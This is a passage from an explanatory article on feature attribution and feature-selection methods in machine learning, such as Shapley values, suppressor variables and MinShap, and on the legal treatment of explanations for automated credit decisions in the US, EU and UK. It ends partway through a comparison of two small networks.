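| Keep as few features as possible while scoring at least 60 | Income and record (70) |
| Keep features for a high score, at a cost of 20 points each | Income and record (70 − 40 = 30) |
| Remove features for a low score, at a cost of 20 points each | Income (20 + 20 = 40) |

The last two tasks apply the same penalty per feature but select different sets. The applicant needs both features for a high score, so an explanation that keeps features must include both. Removing either one is enough to lose the high score, and removing her income lowers the score the most. The form of the penalty also matters. If the penalty is less than 30 points per feature, the third task selects both features, and if it is more, the task selects neither. It never selects income alone, although income is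 the best single feature.

L2X (Learning to Explain) performs the first kind of task, with the number of features set by the user. Its value function measures how well the kept features reproduce the model's full prediction. INVASE (Instance-wise Variable Selection) performs the third kind, so the number of features can vary between inputs, and its value function measures how well the kept features predict the outcome. Both methods train a second model to select the features, so explaining a new input takes only one pass through that model.

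The second task is to find a minimal sufficient subset. A method called minimal image representation does this for photographs by repeatedly removing regions whose absence does not lower the probability of the correct class. The logical definition of sufficiency in the earlier loan guarantor example is stricter because it requires the subset to guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take.

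Attribution and selection can start from the same value function v. They differ in what they return for d features:

attribution: v → (a₁, …, a_d)

selection: v → S, a subset of the features

A feature selection becomes an attribution if each selected feature gets a score of 1 and every other feature gets a 0. Covert and colleagues therefore describe selections as "coarse attributions". For the loan applicant, selecting income and the payment record but not the phone gives scores of 1, 1 and 0, compared with Shapley values of 35, 25 and 0. The coarse scores have no sign and don't add up to the 60 points that need explaining. A 0 also doesn't always mean that the model ignores the feature. If the explanation may contain only one feature, the payment record gets the same 0 as the phone, which the model never uses.

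If v measures accuracy over a whole dataset instead of the output for one input, the three tasks that keep features become ordinary feature selection, as used in model building. Covert and colleagues point out that people don't usually think of global feature selection as a way to explain a model, although it serves the same purpose of finding highly predictive features.

### Why the top scores may not form the best set

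A selection of features is easy to turn into scores, but selecting features by their scores can fail. Suppose two features are exact duplicates, so whichever one a model gets first adds 0.8 to its performance and the other adds nothing. A third feature always adds 0.3.

Each duplicate comes before the other in half of all orders, so its Shapley value is (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. The third feature's value is 0.3. Selecting the two features with the highest scores gives both duplicates, for a total of 0.8. The best pair is one duplicate and the third feature, for a total of 1.1.

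More copies make this worse. With three duplicates, each has a Shapley value of about 0.27, so an analyst who dropped every feature below 0.28 would delete all three copies and lose 0.8, while keeping the feature worth 0.3. Leave-one-out scores are no safer, because removing one duplicate changes nothing, so every copy scores zero.

One remedy is to select features one at a time, recalculating after each selection what each remaining feature would add. This finds the best pair here, because once one duplicate is selected, the other adds 0 and the third feature adds 0.3. It can still fail with the two coin tosses, because neither toss predicts anything without the other.

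Ron Kohavi and George John's 1997 paper on wrapper methods provides useful terms for these cases:

- **Strongly relevant:** removing the feature from the full set loses information about the target.
- **Weakly relevant:** removing it from the full set loses nothing, but it adds information to some smaller set.
- **Irrelevant:** it adds no information to any set.

The duplicates are weakly relevant and the third feature is strongly relevant. To keep all the information, a selection must include every strongly relevant feature and enough weakly relevant ones to supply the information that the other selected features lack. You can't tell from a Shapley value whether a feature is strongly or weakly relevant, and in this example the weakly relevant features have the higher scores.

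### A useful feature that is unrelated to the target

Duplicates are related to the target but may not be worth keeping. The opposite can also happen. Suppose that a model has to recover a signal that is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Its first feature mixes the signal with noise, which is independently 1 or −1, and its second feature measures the noise alone:

x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise

The model computes x₁ − x₂, which equals the signal exactly.

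With x₁ alone, the best possible guess is right 75% of the time, because x₁ reveals the signal when it is 2 or −2 but gives no information about it when it is 0, which happens half the time. With x₂ alone, the best guess is right 50% of the time, which is chance. With both features, it is always right. So x₂ is unrelated to the target, yet adding it to x₁ raises accuracy by 25 percentage points. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because it helps the model cancel out unwanted variation. In Kohavi and John's terms, it is strongly relevant.

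Attribution methods give the suppressor a score:

| Signal | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Interventional Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | Conditional Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the second row, interventional removal gives the suppressor, x₂, all the credit for a correct prediction. The calculation is right, because x₁ has its average value of 0 and only x₂ moves the output from its average. Conditional removal splits the credit equally, since neither feature reveals the signal without the other.

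*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is unusually high. In photographs, lighting and weather can play the same role.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how many methods behave in a similar problem with normally distributed noise. When the noise in the two features is correlated, gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and both versions of SHAP give the suppressor a non-zero score. Ignoring small scores would not solve the problem, because the suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature. By the paper's formula, if the noise in x₁ has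 three times the standard deviation of the noise in x₂ and the two noises have a correlation of 0.8, the best linear model gives the suppressor a weight 2.4 times that of the informative feature.

A few methods did give the suppressor a score of zero, and all of them use the correlations in the data. The simplest, Pattern, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example above, the output is the signal, so its covariance is 0 with x₂ and 1 with x₁.

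### What a suppressor's score means

Haufe, Wilming and their co-authors regard these scores as a serious fault. They think an important feature should have a statistical association with the target, a requirement they call the statistical association property. They also used this definition to build the benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), on which many popular methods did poorly. They argue that people tacitly rely on this property whenever they use scores to check a model, make a scientific discovery or choose something to change in the world.

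Each use can go wrong if the property fails. A doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with a disease may reject an excellent model because age has a high score. A researcher may wrongly report age as a risk factor. An auditor may see a high score for a protected attribute such as sex and conclude that the model discriminates, when the model may be using the attribute to remove its influence from other variables. Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all. In the example above, a change in the noise changes x₁ and x₂ together, so the output stays the same.

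The main reply is that attribution describes the model, and the model's formula does contain x₂. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) expresses this view by calling interventional scores "true to the model", meaning that only features the model uses receive credit. Chen and colleagues introduced that phrase in 2020. Haufe and colleagues accept part of this reply, namely that most attribution methods are meant to find the features a model uses, and that a developer might want exactly that in order to remove unused columns.

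I think the reply succeeds for questions about the program. If a clerk types the wrong age into the medical model while the blood pressure stays the same, the prediction changes, and the score for age indicates this risk. But the score is not evidence about whether age predicts the disease. People often want to use the scores to make such claims, so the criticism of how they use them still stands.

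Requiring an association with the target would also exclude too much. A method with the statistical association property would have to score both coin tosses as unimportant, although together they determine the outcome. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes more generally that combinations of variables can create information that no single variable contains. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only a linear problem, and that suppressors in real data are unlikely to be completely unrelated to the target. The correct score for a suppressor that has some relation to the target is unclear.

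The distinction matters when someone tries to repair a model. Suppose a watermark gets a high attribution score in an image classifier. The model may have learned that watermarked pictures tend to belong to one class, a shortcut that will fail on new data. Or it may be using the watermark as a suppressor, to correct for how the mark alters nearby pixels. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that "correcting" the model in the second case could needlessly lower its performance, and that attribution scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases. A developer could start by checking whether watermarks are more common in one class of the training data.

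### Five kinds of irrelevance

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) approach the disagreement by asking what a score of zero should mean. They define five ways a feature can be irrelevant. The table applies them to the suppressor x₂ and to an informative column's duplicate, which the model ignores.

| Kind | A feature is irrelevant if | Suppressor | Unused duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
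| Functional | changing it never changes the model's output | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Marginal | it is independent of the target | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Conditional | it adds no information to the other features | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Risk-based | the best model without it predicts equally well | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Causal | changing it would not change the target | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

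Haufe and colleagues want importance to imply marginal relevance, while defenders of interventional scores want it to imply functional relevance. A feature is conditionally relevant exactly when it is strongly relevant in Kohavi and John's sense. Someone choosing features for a new model mostly needs risk-based relevance, which depends on the type of model. For example, a linear model may gain nothing from a feature that would help a neural network.

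The framework also applies to fairness. One common criterion, demographic parity, requires a model's predictions to be independent of a protected attribute such as race. This is the same as marginal irrelevance, but with the prediction in place of the target. A lender can make race functionally irrelevant by deleting the race column and still violate demographic parity, because other columns may be correlated with race.

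Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should substitute one method for another, or benchmark them against each other, only if both target the same kind of irrelevance. This rule is reasonable, and it would exclude many simple comparisons between attribution and selection methods.

### When a low SHAP score makes a feature safe to drop

Many scientists use SHAP for selection anyway. They average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, asked whether a low average means that a feature doesn't affect the model. They studied interventional SHAP, the more widely used version.

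Even an average SHAP value of exactly zero does not show that the model ignores a feature. In one counterexample, the model has two features and all the data points lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, although the model's output depends on it. The value is zero because the effect of learning the feature first cancels the effect of learning it second. This can happen because interventional removal evaluates the model at points off the ring, where its outputs can be anything.

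The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values. This keeps each feature's values but removes the correlations between features, so the data include the unrealistic combinations on which interventional SHAP depends. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature whose SHAP value is zero throughout the larger region covered by the shuffled data does not affect the model there, and that a small average SHAP value limits how much the feature can matter. They prove a similar result for KernelSHAP, which holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true Shapley values badly.

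"Safe" here refers to the fitted model. If the average is low enough, a function that ignores the feature can closely match the model's outputs. This doesn't show that the feature is unrelated to the target, since the model may have relied on a duplicate feature instead.

The test can also favor keeping a feature that isn't needed. In the earlier example where x₂ always equals x₁, the model −99x₁ + 100x₂ gives the same output on real data as x₁ or x₂ alone, so either one could be dropped. Both still have large scores because the model depends heavily on each of them when they differ. A high average on shuffled data is therefore a weak reason to keep a feature, although a low one is a good reason to drop it.

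### Replacing the average with the minimum

A Shapley value averages a feature's contributions, so a redundant feature can score well if it contributes when the others are absent. Zheng and Raskutti show this with a chain of three features. The first influences the second, the second influences the third, and only the third directly influences the outcome. Each step adds some random variation. Measured by how much of the outcome's variance they explain, the features contribute as follows:

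| Order of arrival | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anyone who knows the third feature learns nothing more about the outcome from the other two. Their Shapley values are still positive, but their minimum contributions are zero, so MinShap selects only the third feature. Random error makes exact zeros unlikely in real data, so there MinShap keeps a feature if its minimum contribution exceeds a threshold calculated from the errors.

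In simulations with 20 features and 3,000 cases, MinShap selected the right features more accurately than the Lasso and two other methods. One of those two, leave-one-covariate-out, retrains the model without each feature in turn. It kept too many irrelevant features. MinShap also selected similar features across simulated datasets. In three of the four settings, its selections from two datasets overlapped by at least 91% on average, compared with at most 74% for leave-one-covariate-out. But stable selections can still be inaccurate. The Lasso had overlaps of 94% to 100% in the three nonlinear settings, where its accuracy was poor.

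The method assumes that a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set, a property called null monotonicity. Suppressors violate this assumption. In the signal-and-noise example, x₂ adds nothing by itself but adds 25 percentage points of accuracy after x₁. Its minimum contribution is zero, so MinShap would discard it even though the model needs it for perfect accuracy.

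Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assuming that the target does not influence any feature, which they describe as standard in machine learning. The assumption seems doubtful for many applications, since a disease causes the symptoms that a diagnostic model receives, and an object in front of a camera causes the pixels. Their simulations generate the target from the features, so they do not test what happens when the target influences the features.

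Exact duplicates are also a problem. In the earlier example, both copies have a minimum contribution of zero, so MinShap would keep only the third feature, worth 0.3. The method's guarantees assume there are no exact copies, but analysts often have near-copies, such as two measurements of the same quantity. MinShap is suited to finding strongly relevant features, and an analyst who uses it should check separately whether it has removed a whole group of interchangeable features.

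### Testing features after selecting them

Selecting features by score and then testing them on the same data raises the chance of a false positive, even when the scores are appropriate. Suppose ten independent features are all pure noise. If an analyst picks one before looking at the data and tests it at the usual 5% level, the chance of a false positive is 5%. If she instead tests the feature with the strongest apparent effect, the chance is about 40%, because she gets a false positive if any of the ten would pass the test.

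Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*, correct for this. They score each feature by how much it reduces a regression model's error, averaged over all subsets of the other features with Shapley weights, and select the features with the highest scores. To test a selected feature, they vary the strength of its apparent effect while holding the rest of the data fixed, and find which strengths would have led to the same selection. They then compare the observed strength only with those. A feature that was barely selected therefore needs stronger evidence to count as significant than it would in an ordinary test.

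In simulations with no real effects, the corrected test gave false positives about 5% of the time, as intended, while the uncorrected test gave too many. The usual conservative alternative, a Bonferroni correction, accounts for every selection that could have occurred, so it misses many real effects. On eight real datasets with samples of 20 cases, the corrected test found a significant effect in 11% to 77% of trials, compared with at most 8% for Bonferroni. These rates measure the test's power only if the selected features matter, which Shida and colleagues assume.

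The guarantee requires normally distributed noise with a known variance. The method also has to consider every subset of the features, so it is practical only when there are few. It does not test for redundancy. A feature passes if it helps alongside at least one subset of the other selected features, including the empty set, so both members of a duplicate pair could pass. For simple linear effects, the paper shows that when two correlated features are the only ones selected, their tests can have the same null hypothesis even though their scores differ, so a significant result can't show which of the two matters.

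### SHAP-based selection in a study of falls

Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) tested SHAP-based selection on the medical records of 220,341 people aged 50 or older in Scotland, 3.85% of whom had a fall or a related injury within a year. They wanted to improve a Cox model, the standard statistical model for this kind of risk, which doctors can inspect directly. They first trained a more complex model, a random survival forest, then used its SHAP scores to recommend which features the Cox model should leave out and where it should include curved effects or interactions.

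The procedure excluded 15 of the 59 candidate features, eight of them classes of medication and seven of them medical conditions. The revised model had a C-index of 0.719, compared with 0.715 for the original. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives a higher risk to the one who falls first, so guessing would score 0.5. The difference of 0.004 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.007) is unlikely to be due to chance, but it means the revised model ranks about four more pairs correctly in every thousand.

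Such a small gain shows that the Cox model didn't need the 15 features. Those medications and conditions may still be related to falls, since the 44 remaining features, which include a measure of frailty, may contain much of the same information. The gain is also weak evidence that dropping features improved the predictions. The revised model added curved effects for age, frailty, body mass index and area deprivation, as well as four interactions with age, and any of these could account for the improvement. These additions also replaced most of the parameters removed with the 15 features, so the model shrank only from 73 parameters to 70.

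Selection had a clearer benefit when it started with all 409 available features. It excluded 304 of them and reduced the model from 423 parameters to 129, while the C-index rose from 0.713 to 0.722. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too similar, improved from 0.846 to 0.952. A slope well below 1 is a typical sign of overfitting, which is expected in a model with hundreds of unnecessary parameters. But the revised model built from 409 candidates scored only 0.003 higher than the one built from 59, so the 350 additional features contributed very little.

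## Why feature attribution is called outcome-oriented

Feature attribution is called outcome-oriented because it identifies which inputs led to a given output, without describing the rules or mechanism that produced it. The Scottish falls study used SHAP scores to improve a model, but a patient whom such a model rates as high risk has the narrower question of why she got that rating. Feature attribution can show her how much her age and her frailty each added to the rating, but not how the model combines the two.

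"Outcome" here means the model's output. Doctors normally use the word for what happens to the patient, such as a fall, and in earlier sections it meant the event that a model predicts. The scores explain why the model gave a high risk, not why people fall. For example, a suppressor can have a high score even though it is unrelated to the event.

The label draws on three distinctions, which computer scientists, scholars of law and technology, and a regulator made for different purposes. These distinctions don't all put the boundary in the same place.

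### Explaining an outcome, a model or its behaviour

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, sort explanation methods by the problem they solve. For a black box, a model whose reasoning people can't follow, they describe three problems:

- **Model explanation:** find an understandable model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the black box as a whole.
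- **Outcome explanation:** give the reasons for the prediction on one input, without explaining the model's whole logic.
- **Inspection:** produce a picture or text that helps people understand how the black box works, or why it returns some predictions more often than others.

In the loan example, the table of all four scores would explain the model. The statement "Her income added 35 points and her payment record added 25" explains an outcome. A chart of how the average score changes with income would be an inspection of the model.

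Feature attribution does not fall entirely under outcome explanation, because only local scores are about a single outcome. Guidotti and colleagues give, as an example of inspection, techniques that vary a model's inputs, observe the predictions and chart each feature's importance. Permutation importance, which summarises a whole dataset, is closer to these techniques than to an explanation of a single prediction.

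Even local scores fit the formal definition unevenly. Let b be the black box, D a dataset and x the input. An outcome explanation in the survey's sense has two steps:

imitate(b, D) = c

explain(b, c, x) = e

The first step is to find a simple model c that imitates the black box locally, and the second is to derive an explanation e from it. LIME follows these steps, with the fitted line as c and its coefficients as e. Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out serve the purpose that the definition describes but do not follow its procedure, because they calculate their scores directly from the black box.

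### The facts or the rules

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, instead distinguish outcome-based explanations, which describe the facts that proved relevant to a decision, from logic-based explanations, which describe the rules by which the system makes decisions in general. They call laws that require the main reasons for a particular decision "outcome-oriented", and they consider tools that rank the features behind one decision well suited to such laws. This usage comes closest to the sense in which feature attribution is outcome-oriented.

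The loan formula shows how much the facts leave out. Suppose a second lender uses

score = 10 + 35A + 25B

where A is again a steady income and B a clean payment record. Compared with an applicant who has neither, someone with both gets 70 points from either lender, and her Shapley values are 35 and 25 in both cases. But someone with a steady income and missed payments gets 30 points from the first lender and 45 from the second. If both lenders approve anyone with at least 40 points, only the second approves him. The first applicant's explanation could not have told him which lender to choose.

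Selbst and Barocas warn that people who hear the reasons for one decision tend to assume that the same reasons apply to similar cases, although a complex model may treat those cases quite differently.

### Outcome and process in the UK guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published guidance with the Alan Turing Institute in May 2020. One chapter, *What goes into an explanation?*, distinguishes outcome-based explanations from process-based ones. An outcome-based explanation covers what happened in a particular decision, while a process-based explanation covers how an organisation governed the system's design and use, for example where it got the training data and how it tested for bias.

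"Process" in this guidance therefore means the conduct of the people responsible for the model, not the model's computation. An account of how a neural network transforms its input layer by layer would not count as process-based.

The ICO's outcome-based explanations also cover more than those of Selbst and Barocas. They should describe how the model's variables and rules turn inputs into outputs, which Selbst and Barocas would call its logic. If a person makes the final decision with the model's help, the organisation should also explain how and why that person reached it. For example, a loan officer might see a score of 70 and still refuse the applicant because of something in her file. The attribution explains the score but not the refusal, so in the ICO's terms it is one part of an outcome-based explanation.

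### The appeal of explaining one case

People usually ask for an explanation because of something that happened to them. The ICO says they may want to use it to challenge the decision, or to change their behaviour and get a better result next time. A list of the facts that affected the decision can help them challenge it even if the rules stay hidden. For example, an applicant who has never missed a payment but learns that missed payments lowered her score knows which record to dispute.

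Organisations have their own reasons to prefer this kind of explanation. With LIME or KernelSHAP, a lender can explain decisions from a model it bought from another company and cannot inspect. It can also give reasons without publishing a formula that competitors could copy or applicants could exploit. A complete description of the model may not help the applicant much, since one with hundreds of interacting features would overwhelm almost anyone.

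A list of facts also resembles what some laws already required of lenders before machine learning became common.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Selbst and Barocas wrote in 2018 that US law required a creditor that refused an application to send the applicant an adverse action notice with specific reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act imposed this duty, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act later extended it to other uses of credit information, such as employment decisions.

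Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, required the notice to give the principal reasons. A creditor could not simply reply that the applicant had failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation's sample form listed 24 reasons, including "no credit file" and "length of employment". According to the official commentary, creditors did not have to describe how or why a factor had counted against the applicant. The commentary also said that giving more than four reasons was unlikely to help the applicant.

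These rules call for something like a short list of negative attribution scores. Selbst and Barocas report that creditors often constrain their models so that raising a given feature can only move the score in one direction. Creditors can then rank the features by how far an applicant differs from an ideal customer and report the top four. In a linear model, those differences, measured in points of the score, are attributions with the ideal customer as the baseline.

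As with any attribution, a different baseline can change the answer. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant whose score has two parts:

| | Income | Payment history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 30 | 15 |
| Ideal customer's points | 50 | 30 |
| Average applicant's points | 20 | 25 |
| Attribution score compared with the ideal customer | −20 | −15 |
| Attribution score compared with the average applicant | +10 | −10 |

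Her income is the main reason for the refusal if she is compared with the ideal customer, but if she is compared with the average applicant, her income helped her and her payment history is the only reason. Both explanations are arithmetically correct, but they would lead her to work on different things.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. In 2018, Selbst and Barocas interpreted this as requiring logic-based explanations, and they thought tools that rank the features behind a single decision were unlikely to satisfy it.

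The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good, which did not match the refusal.

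According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would not be concise or intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side.

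The ruling combines the two categories of Selbst and Barocas. "Procedure and principles" suggests rules, but the explanation concerns one person's result and has to be short enough for her to follow. Attribution scores would tell her which data mattered. They would tell her less about how the company used the data, because they do not show how the features interact. A company that sent only a list of scores would be taking a legal risk.

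The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an August 2026 update from the law firm White & Case, describes them as still under negotiation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. In the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It will probably matter most when a human makes the final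 decision, because the GDPR's right covers fully automated decisions.

The phrase "main elements of the decision" is closer to a list of important features than the GDPR's wording is. But the duty to explain the system's role goes beyond the model, because a model's output is different from a human decision based on it, a distinction the ICO also makes.

Article 86 covers credit scoring because the Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) says the rules for such systems start to apply on 2 December 2027, after the EU adopted a postponement in summer 2026. The start date of Article 86 is less clear. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's account of the proposal, describes a delay to Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Article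 86 may therefore apply from the Act's original deadline of 2 August 2026, although the rules that define high-risk systems are in the delayed chapter.

Parliament changed the UK's version of the GDPR in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that the old law generally prohibited fully automated decisions with significant effects, apart from narrow exceptions. Since 5 February 2026, the law has allowed more of these decisions but required safeguards.

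The 2020 guidance, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, is advice on good practice rather than a statutory code. A notice on it states that it is under review because of the new Act. The ICO also consulted on separate guidance about automated decisions between March and May 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the draft advises organisations not to give people overly technical explanations of algorithms or code.

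### One point short

Winnie Taylor, a legal scholar, tested the American approach shortly after it became law, using an example that Selbst and Barocas retell. A credit score adds up points for eight features, such as whether the applicant owns a home, has a home phone and works in a certain occupation. An applicant misses the pass mark by one point. A small improvement in any of the eight features would have changed the decision, so the lender could list all of them as principal reasons.

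Ranking the features by attribution score correctly shows where the applicant lost the most points, but it may not show the easiest way for her to get the loan. Suppose that, compared with the ideal customer, she lost 20 points for renting her home and 1 point for having no phone. Buying a phone would have got her the loan just as surely as buying a house. If the lender names only the four largest losses, it may leave out the one she could most easily fix.

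A short account of the rules would help her more. The lender adds up points for eight features, and she scored one point below the pass mark. Selbst and Barocas expect the problem to get worse with machine learning, because a model may get its accuracy from combining hundreds of features that each contribute a little. Listing them all would be useless and choosing a few would be arbitrary, so attribution would work worst for the models that most need explaining.

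Taylor also described a real scoring system, which awarded these points for the time an applicant had lived at the same address:

| Time at address | Points |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1½ years to 3 years 5 months | 27 |
| 7½ years | 39 |

Under these rules, an applicant who had lived somewhere for two years would gain 12 points by moving house, and staying would not earn her as many until she had been there for seven and a half years. If her notice gave the reason "length of residence", she would naturally conclude that she should stay. That reason would be true, and an attribution score of −12 would be accurate, but she could not tell from either whether to move or stay.

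### What one person's reasons cannot reveal

Congress also intended adverse action notices to discourage discrimination. Selbst and Barocas think they work only against the most blatant kind, where a lender counts an applicant's race against her and would have to either admit it or lie. A lender that used a stand-in for race, such as a feature much more common in one racial group, could report that feature honestly and reveal nothing improper.

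Patterns across many decisions are even harder to see. Suppose a lender refuses 20% of applicants from one group and 40% from another, and truthfully tells everyone it refuses that their income was too low. No applicant can detect the difference between the groups, because each knows about only one decision. More precise attribution scores would not help, because applicants would still lack information about other people.

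Knowing the rules would help somewhat by exposing any that are openly objectionable. But Selbst and Barocas point out that harmless-looking rules can affect groups very differently, depending on how common each feature is in each group. An auditor with the full record of decisions can compare the groups' refusal rates without any explanation of the model. Attribution scores can then help the auditor look for the features that produce the gap.

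A reason can also be clear without being good. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to us based on the fruit we eat for breakfast. An attribution method could correctly give the fruit the highest score, and we would still not know whether the connection was sound or why anyone should rely on it. Selbst and Barocas argue that finding this out requires examining how the developers built the model: what they tried, what they rejected and what constrained their choices. Attribution scores cannot replace this examination, which is close to what the ICO calls a process-based explanation.

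### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. If a lender approves scores of at least 60, its explanation to a rejected applicant could be: "You would have got the loan if you had missed no payments." The usual aim is to find the smallest such change. For an input x, this means looking for another input x′ that

minimises distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 60

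Like local attribution, a counterfactual explanation explains one person's outcome and can work without access to the model's internals. But the two can give different impressions. Take an applicant to the original lender who has neither a steady income nor a clean record, and who scores 10. Compared with an applicant who has both, her Shapley values are −35 for income and −25 for the payment record. She might expect a steady income to add 35 points to her score, but alone it would add only 20, bringing her to 30. The counterfactual explanation is more useful to her because it shows that she would need both to be approved.

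In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice suggested telling people how a change in their data would have affected the result, which is also closer to a counterfactual than to a score. A further advantage of a counterfactual is that it is a definite claim about the model, which anyone who can submit the altered application can check.

A counterfactual still does not solve the problem of choosing among reasons. The applicant who was one point short has at least eight correct counterfactuals. To call one the smallest, the lender has to decide whether a slightly higher income is a bigger change than another six months at the same address. A counterfactual also omits whatever counted in the applicant's favour, and it can require an impossible change, such as undoing a missed payment.

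A change in one feature's value also doesn't always correspond to a change that someone can make. An applicant who takes a better-paid job raises her income but also resets her length of employment, which could cancel out the effect of the higher income.

Some companies let people explore such changes. Selbst and Barocas describe a simulator from Credit Karma, a consumer finance company, that shows users how a new loan or credit card would affect their credit score. This gives users some sense of how the rules work for someone in their position, although the same step could affect another person's score differently. Selbst and Barocas worry that when the model is complex, users will wrongly infer simple rules from a few trials.

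### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with models that are interpretable by design, such as short lists of rules or simple point systems, instead of using black boxes and explaining them afterwards. Guidotti and colleagues treat building such models as a separate problem, which they call transparent box design.

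Her main argument is about faithfulness. A separate explanation that matched a complex model on every input could replace the model. Any other explanation must be wrong about some inputs, and the reader cannot tell which. This is a serious problem for methods that imitate a model, such as LIME. It is less serious for a leave-one-out score, which is an exact fact about the model, though it describes only a small part of the model's behavior.

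She also disputes the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. Selbst and Barocas report that many practitioners hold this belief, but that researchers have criticised the comparisons behind it for lacking a rigorous definition of interpretability or empirical support. Removing unnecessary features can make a model simpler and more accurate. Banks and insurers have used small, simple models for decades, though Selbst and Barocas think this may have made their predictions less accurate.

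Interpretable models are a less readily available alternative for photographs and text. Guidotti and colleagues note that some of the standard ones cannot be applied directly to such data. Even a short rule about the brightness of a single pixel would mean nothing to a reader.

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, replies to Rudin and other critics that an explanation can justify a decision without being complete, or even faithful to the underlying computation. We already accept such explanations from people. A judge may give a lenient sentence because she believes the offender is remorseful and she wants to rehabilitate him, and nobody asks her to explain what happened in her brain. Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli argues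 that, in many cases, it is enough for an explanation to describe the decision roughly in terms of beliefs and desires, and to track what the system does.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands a full account of the computation, since human decision-makers could not provide one either. But attribution scores must still track the system's behaviour, and they often don't. The two lenders described earlier gave one applicant identical attribution scores and then treated the next applicant differently. The comparison with the judge is also imperfect, because a lender can choose a simpler model, while a court can't make a judge's brain easier to read.

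Rudin therefore has the stronger case for credit decisions based on a few dozen meaningful features, and a lender that prefers a black box should have to show what it gains from the extra complexity. There may be no simple model of comparable accuracy for reading scans or documents.

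## How it differs from explaining a model's internal structure

When no simple model is accurate enough, researchers can still look for a mechanistic explanation of the complex one, which is an account of the internal representations and computations that lead from input to output. Two small networks that reproduce the loan scores show how this differs from feature attribution.

### Two networks with the same scores

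Many networks can produce the lender's four scores. In the two below, A is again a steady income, B is a clean payment record, and ReLU turns negative values into 0.

Network 1: score = 10 + 20A + 10B + 30 × ReLU(A + B − 1)

Network 2: score = 10 + 20 × ReLU(A − B) + 10 × ReLU(B − A) + 60 × ReLU(A + B − 1)

| Applicant has | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
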